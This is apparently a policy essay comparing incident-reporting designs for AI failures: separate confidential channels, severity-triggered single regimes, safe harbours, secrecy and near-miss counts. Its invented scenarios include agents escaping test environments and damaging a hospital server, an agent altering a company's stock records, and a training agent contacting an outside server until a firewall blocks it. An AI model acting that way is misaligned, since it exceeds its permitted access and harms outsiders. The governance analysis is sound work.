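Research has found that few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to penalize them. An engineer who expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to the agency that imposes it. This supports having two channels, divided by purpose rather than by whether the failure occurred in development or deployment. Near misses from training and from released products could go to an agency that only studies them, while serious harm from either stage could go to a regulator.

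Another option is to separate reports by type of failure. McGregor observes that specialists in cybersecurity and in general safety have different priorities and methods, and that forcing one group's methods on the other slows adoption. Reports of a stolen model and of a flattering chatbot may need different forms and different experts, whether the models were in development or in deployment.

Voluntary channels have a mixed record. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system has received over two million reports and has revealed hazards that no other source had. The US railway regulator set up a system modeled on it, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

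Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example. AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has very few unions. A channel for development failures would also depend on a handful of companies, so it could have a large gap if even one did not take part. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

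### Could a company choose the lighter channel?

If one channel has fewer duties or more secrecy than the other, a company has a reason to describe its failures so that they qualify for it. Wei and Heim recount similar behavior in the car industry, where manufacturers avoided unclear rules on safety defects by denying that a defect existed or that it affected safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same fault.

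Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting requirements, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

An AI developer would have similar opportunities. It keeps testing its models after release, so it could present a fault in a product as the result of a test. To make this harder, the stricter channel should govern whenever both might apply, and the company should report to a single contact point, where officials decide who handles the case. The US Coast Guard runs a centre like this, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency.

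A single regime would not end the problem, because companies would argue about severity instead of stage. Stage is easier to establish than severity when there is a recorded release date, because estimating catastrophic risk requires judgement. But it is no easier for models used internally, because companies and regulators disagree about whether those models count as deployed.

### What if one fault appears at both stages?

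In the invented case of the misplaced decimal point, a bug in training led to wrong doses months after release. With two channels, one agency might learn about the bug and another about the doses, and neither would have the full explanation unless they linked their records.

Overlapping reports can be useful, but only if somebody combines the records. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the Federal Aviation Administration's database and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed. American cybersecurity rules are a warning, because 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates.

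The division by stage is harder to apply to models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the original developer of such a model often cannot observe what happens to it afterwards. Suppose a clinic downloads a model that was released a year ago and retrains it on its own records, and the model leaks patient data during a trial. The clinic is still developing its version, although the original developer considers the model released. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, and want regulators to judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting as well as by the computing power used to train it. Under that approach, the clinic's report would matter more than whether the model was labelled as released or in development.

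### Would regulators drown in trivial reports?

Near misses are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and under 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for AI, but it could easily be higher because developers run so many automated tests. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that serious cases would get lost, and it also warns that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, so nobody could compare the results.

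This is a good objection to requiring a separate, urgent report for every near miss. It is much weaker against a periodic report of totals, with individual reports only for escapes that got past an important safeguard. The regulator would still need enough staff to read these reports, and the Frontier Model Forum is right that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond.

A total is also hard to interpret without a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026) notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that regulators of self-driving cars can divide crashes by miles driven, but that most uses of AI have no comparable figure.

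Failure rates are easiest to calculate for development failures, because a developer can count its own tests. Anthropic knew how many runs it had searched, while nobody could say how many times a chatbot had given medical advice that someone then followed. Unmanageable numbers would therefore be an odd reason to exclude development failures from reporting.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Companies may change their behavior before they have anything to report, because candid reports could become evidence in lawsuits. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately write less down. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Matias and Zhang think New York's law already gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts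 of interest.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions. Kolt and colleagues suggest copying the safe harbours used in environmental and financial regulation, and GovAI would begin with pilots. There is some evidence that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. That figure may not apply to companies, because a company with a legal department is in a different position from a doctor deciding whether to admit a mistake.

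The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) takes a more cautious view, treating liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for other obligations. This does not rule out a limited safe harbour.

Suppose a developer knows for two months that its agents keep escaping from tests. It does nothing until they damage a hospital's server, then reports the damage within a day. Three kinds of protection would treat it very differently:

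- **Immunity from lawsuits** would leave the hospital to pay for the damage, and would reward the developer for a prompt report after two months of negligence.
- **A reduced fine** would give the developer some credit for reporting quickly, while the hospital could still sue.
- **Keeping the report out of court** would stop the hospital's lawyers from using the developer's own account against it, but they could still rely on other evidence.

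The third kind is less fair than it looks, because it would hurt the victims of development failures more than customers. A customer has its own records of how a product behaved, while the hospital had no part in the test and may have only a few lines in a server log. The protection should therefore cover only the report itself, so a court could still order the developer to produce the original transcripts and internal messages. The protection should also end if the company left out important facts it knew.

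A narrow safe harbour might persuade few companies to report, because plaintiffs could still obtain the underlying evidence. That is a reason to test it in a pilot, as GovAI proposes, before limiting victims' rights further.

### Secrecy and its costs

A report on how a model got out of a test environment could help someone repeat the method. Kolt and colleagues worry that criminals could intercept reports and that authorised readers could misuse them. Good security is the first quality they look for in a government recipient. They also suggest dividing sensitive information within government, so that an agency for biological security might receive details that others do not. A separate channel for development failures would have the drawback of collecting the weaknesses of several unreleased models in one place.

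Secrecy is also harder to end for AI failures than for ordinary software flaws. A company can keep a software flaw secret until a repair is ready, then publish. Wei and Heim point out that unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic, and that developers can't easily remove it from the model itself. If reports must wait for a repair, some might stay secret indefinitely. Setting a date on which officials must reconsider each confidential report would avoid this.

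The people affected by a failure have the most to lose from secrecy. In the stray test, where an agent altered a real company's stock records, a confidential report to a regulator would not have helped the company repair them. The reply is that telling the victim should be a separate duty that applies even when the report is confidential.

That still leaves people who were not directly affected but might be next. Removing the developer's name would let a regulator publish more, but Kolt and colleagues admit that readers could sometimes guess it from the tests involved. A confidential channel would also have to replace the warning that public disclosure gives other developers. If OpenAI had told only a regulator about Hugging Face, the regulator would have needed to alert Anthropic within days to prompt the same search.

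### The three positions in practice

Three invented events show what the positions imply. In the first, an agent in training tries to contact an outside server, and a firewall blocks it. The second is the stray test, and the third is the misplaced decimal point, in which some of the overdosed animals die.

| Event | Separate confidential channel | One regime, triggered by severity | Mandatory reports only after release |
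|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked connection in training | The developer reports it in confidence | The developer reports it only if the rules include near misses | The developer may share it or say nothing |
| Stray test | The government learns of it, but the warehouse company may not | The developer must report it if the damage is serious enough | The developer has no duty to report, despite the damage |
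| Decimal point | One agency hears about the doses and another about the bug | One agency hears about both, if the deaths meet the threshold | The regulator hears about the doses, and about the bug only if the report must cover causes |

The separate channel is the most useful of the three for the blocked connection. One attempt is trivial because the firewall worked, so a rule that assesses each event by its severity might never capture a thousand attempts in a week, which would be important. GovAI's version of a single regime avoids this problem by including near misses, and would work better if developers could report them as totals.

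The stray test is the hardest case for the third position. The warehouse company suffers the same damage whether the agent is a product or a prototype, and it has no contract with the developer in either case. Voluntary sharing might warn other AI companies, but the developer could choose not to tell the warehouse company. A duty to report harm to outsiders at any stage would solve the problem without requiring reports of every failed experiment.

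The decimal point case favours a single regime, since one agency could connect the deaths to the scoring code, but only if the reporting threshold were low enough. No person was hurt, and the losses would be far below the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A regime that covered every stage but kept that threshold would produce no report, while a rule limited to released products would produce one if it covered serious damage to property.
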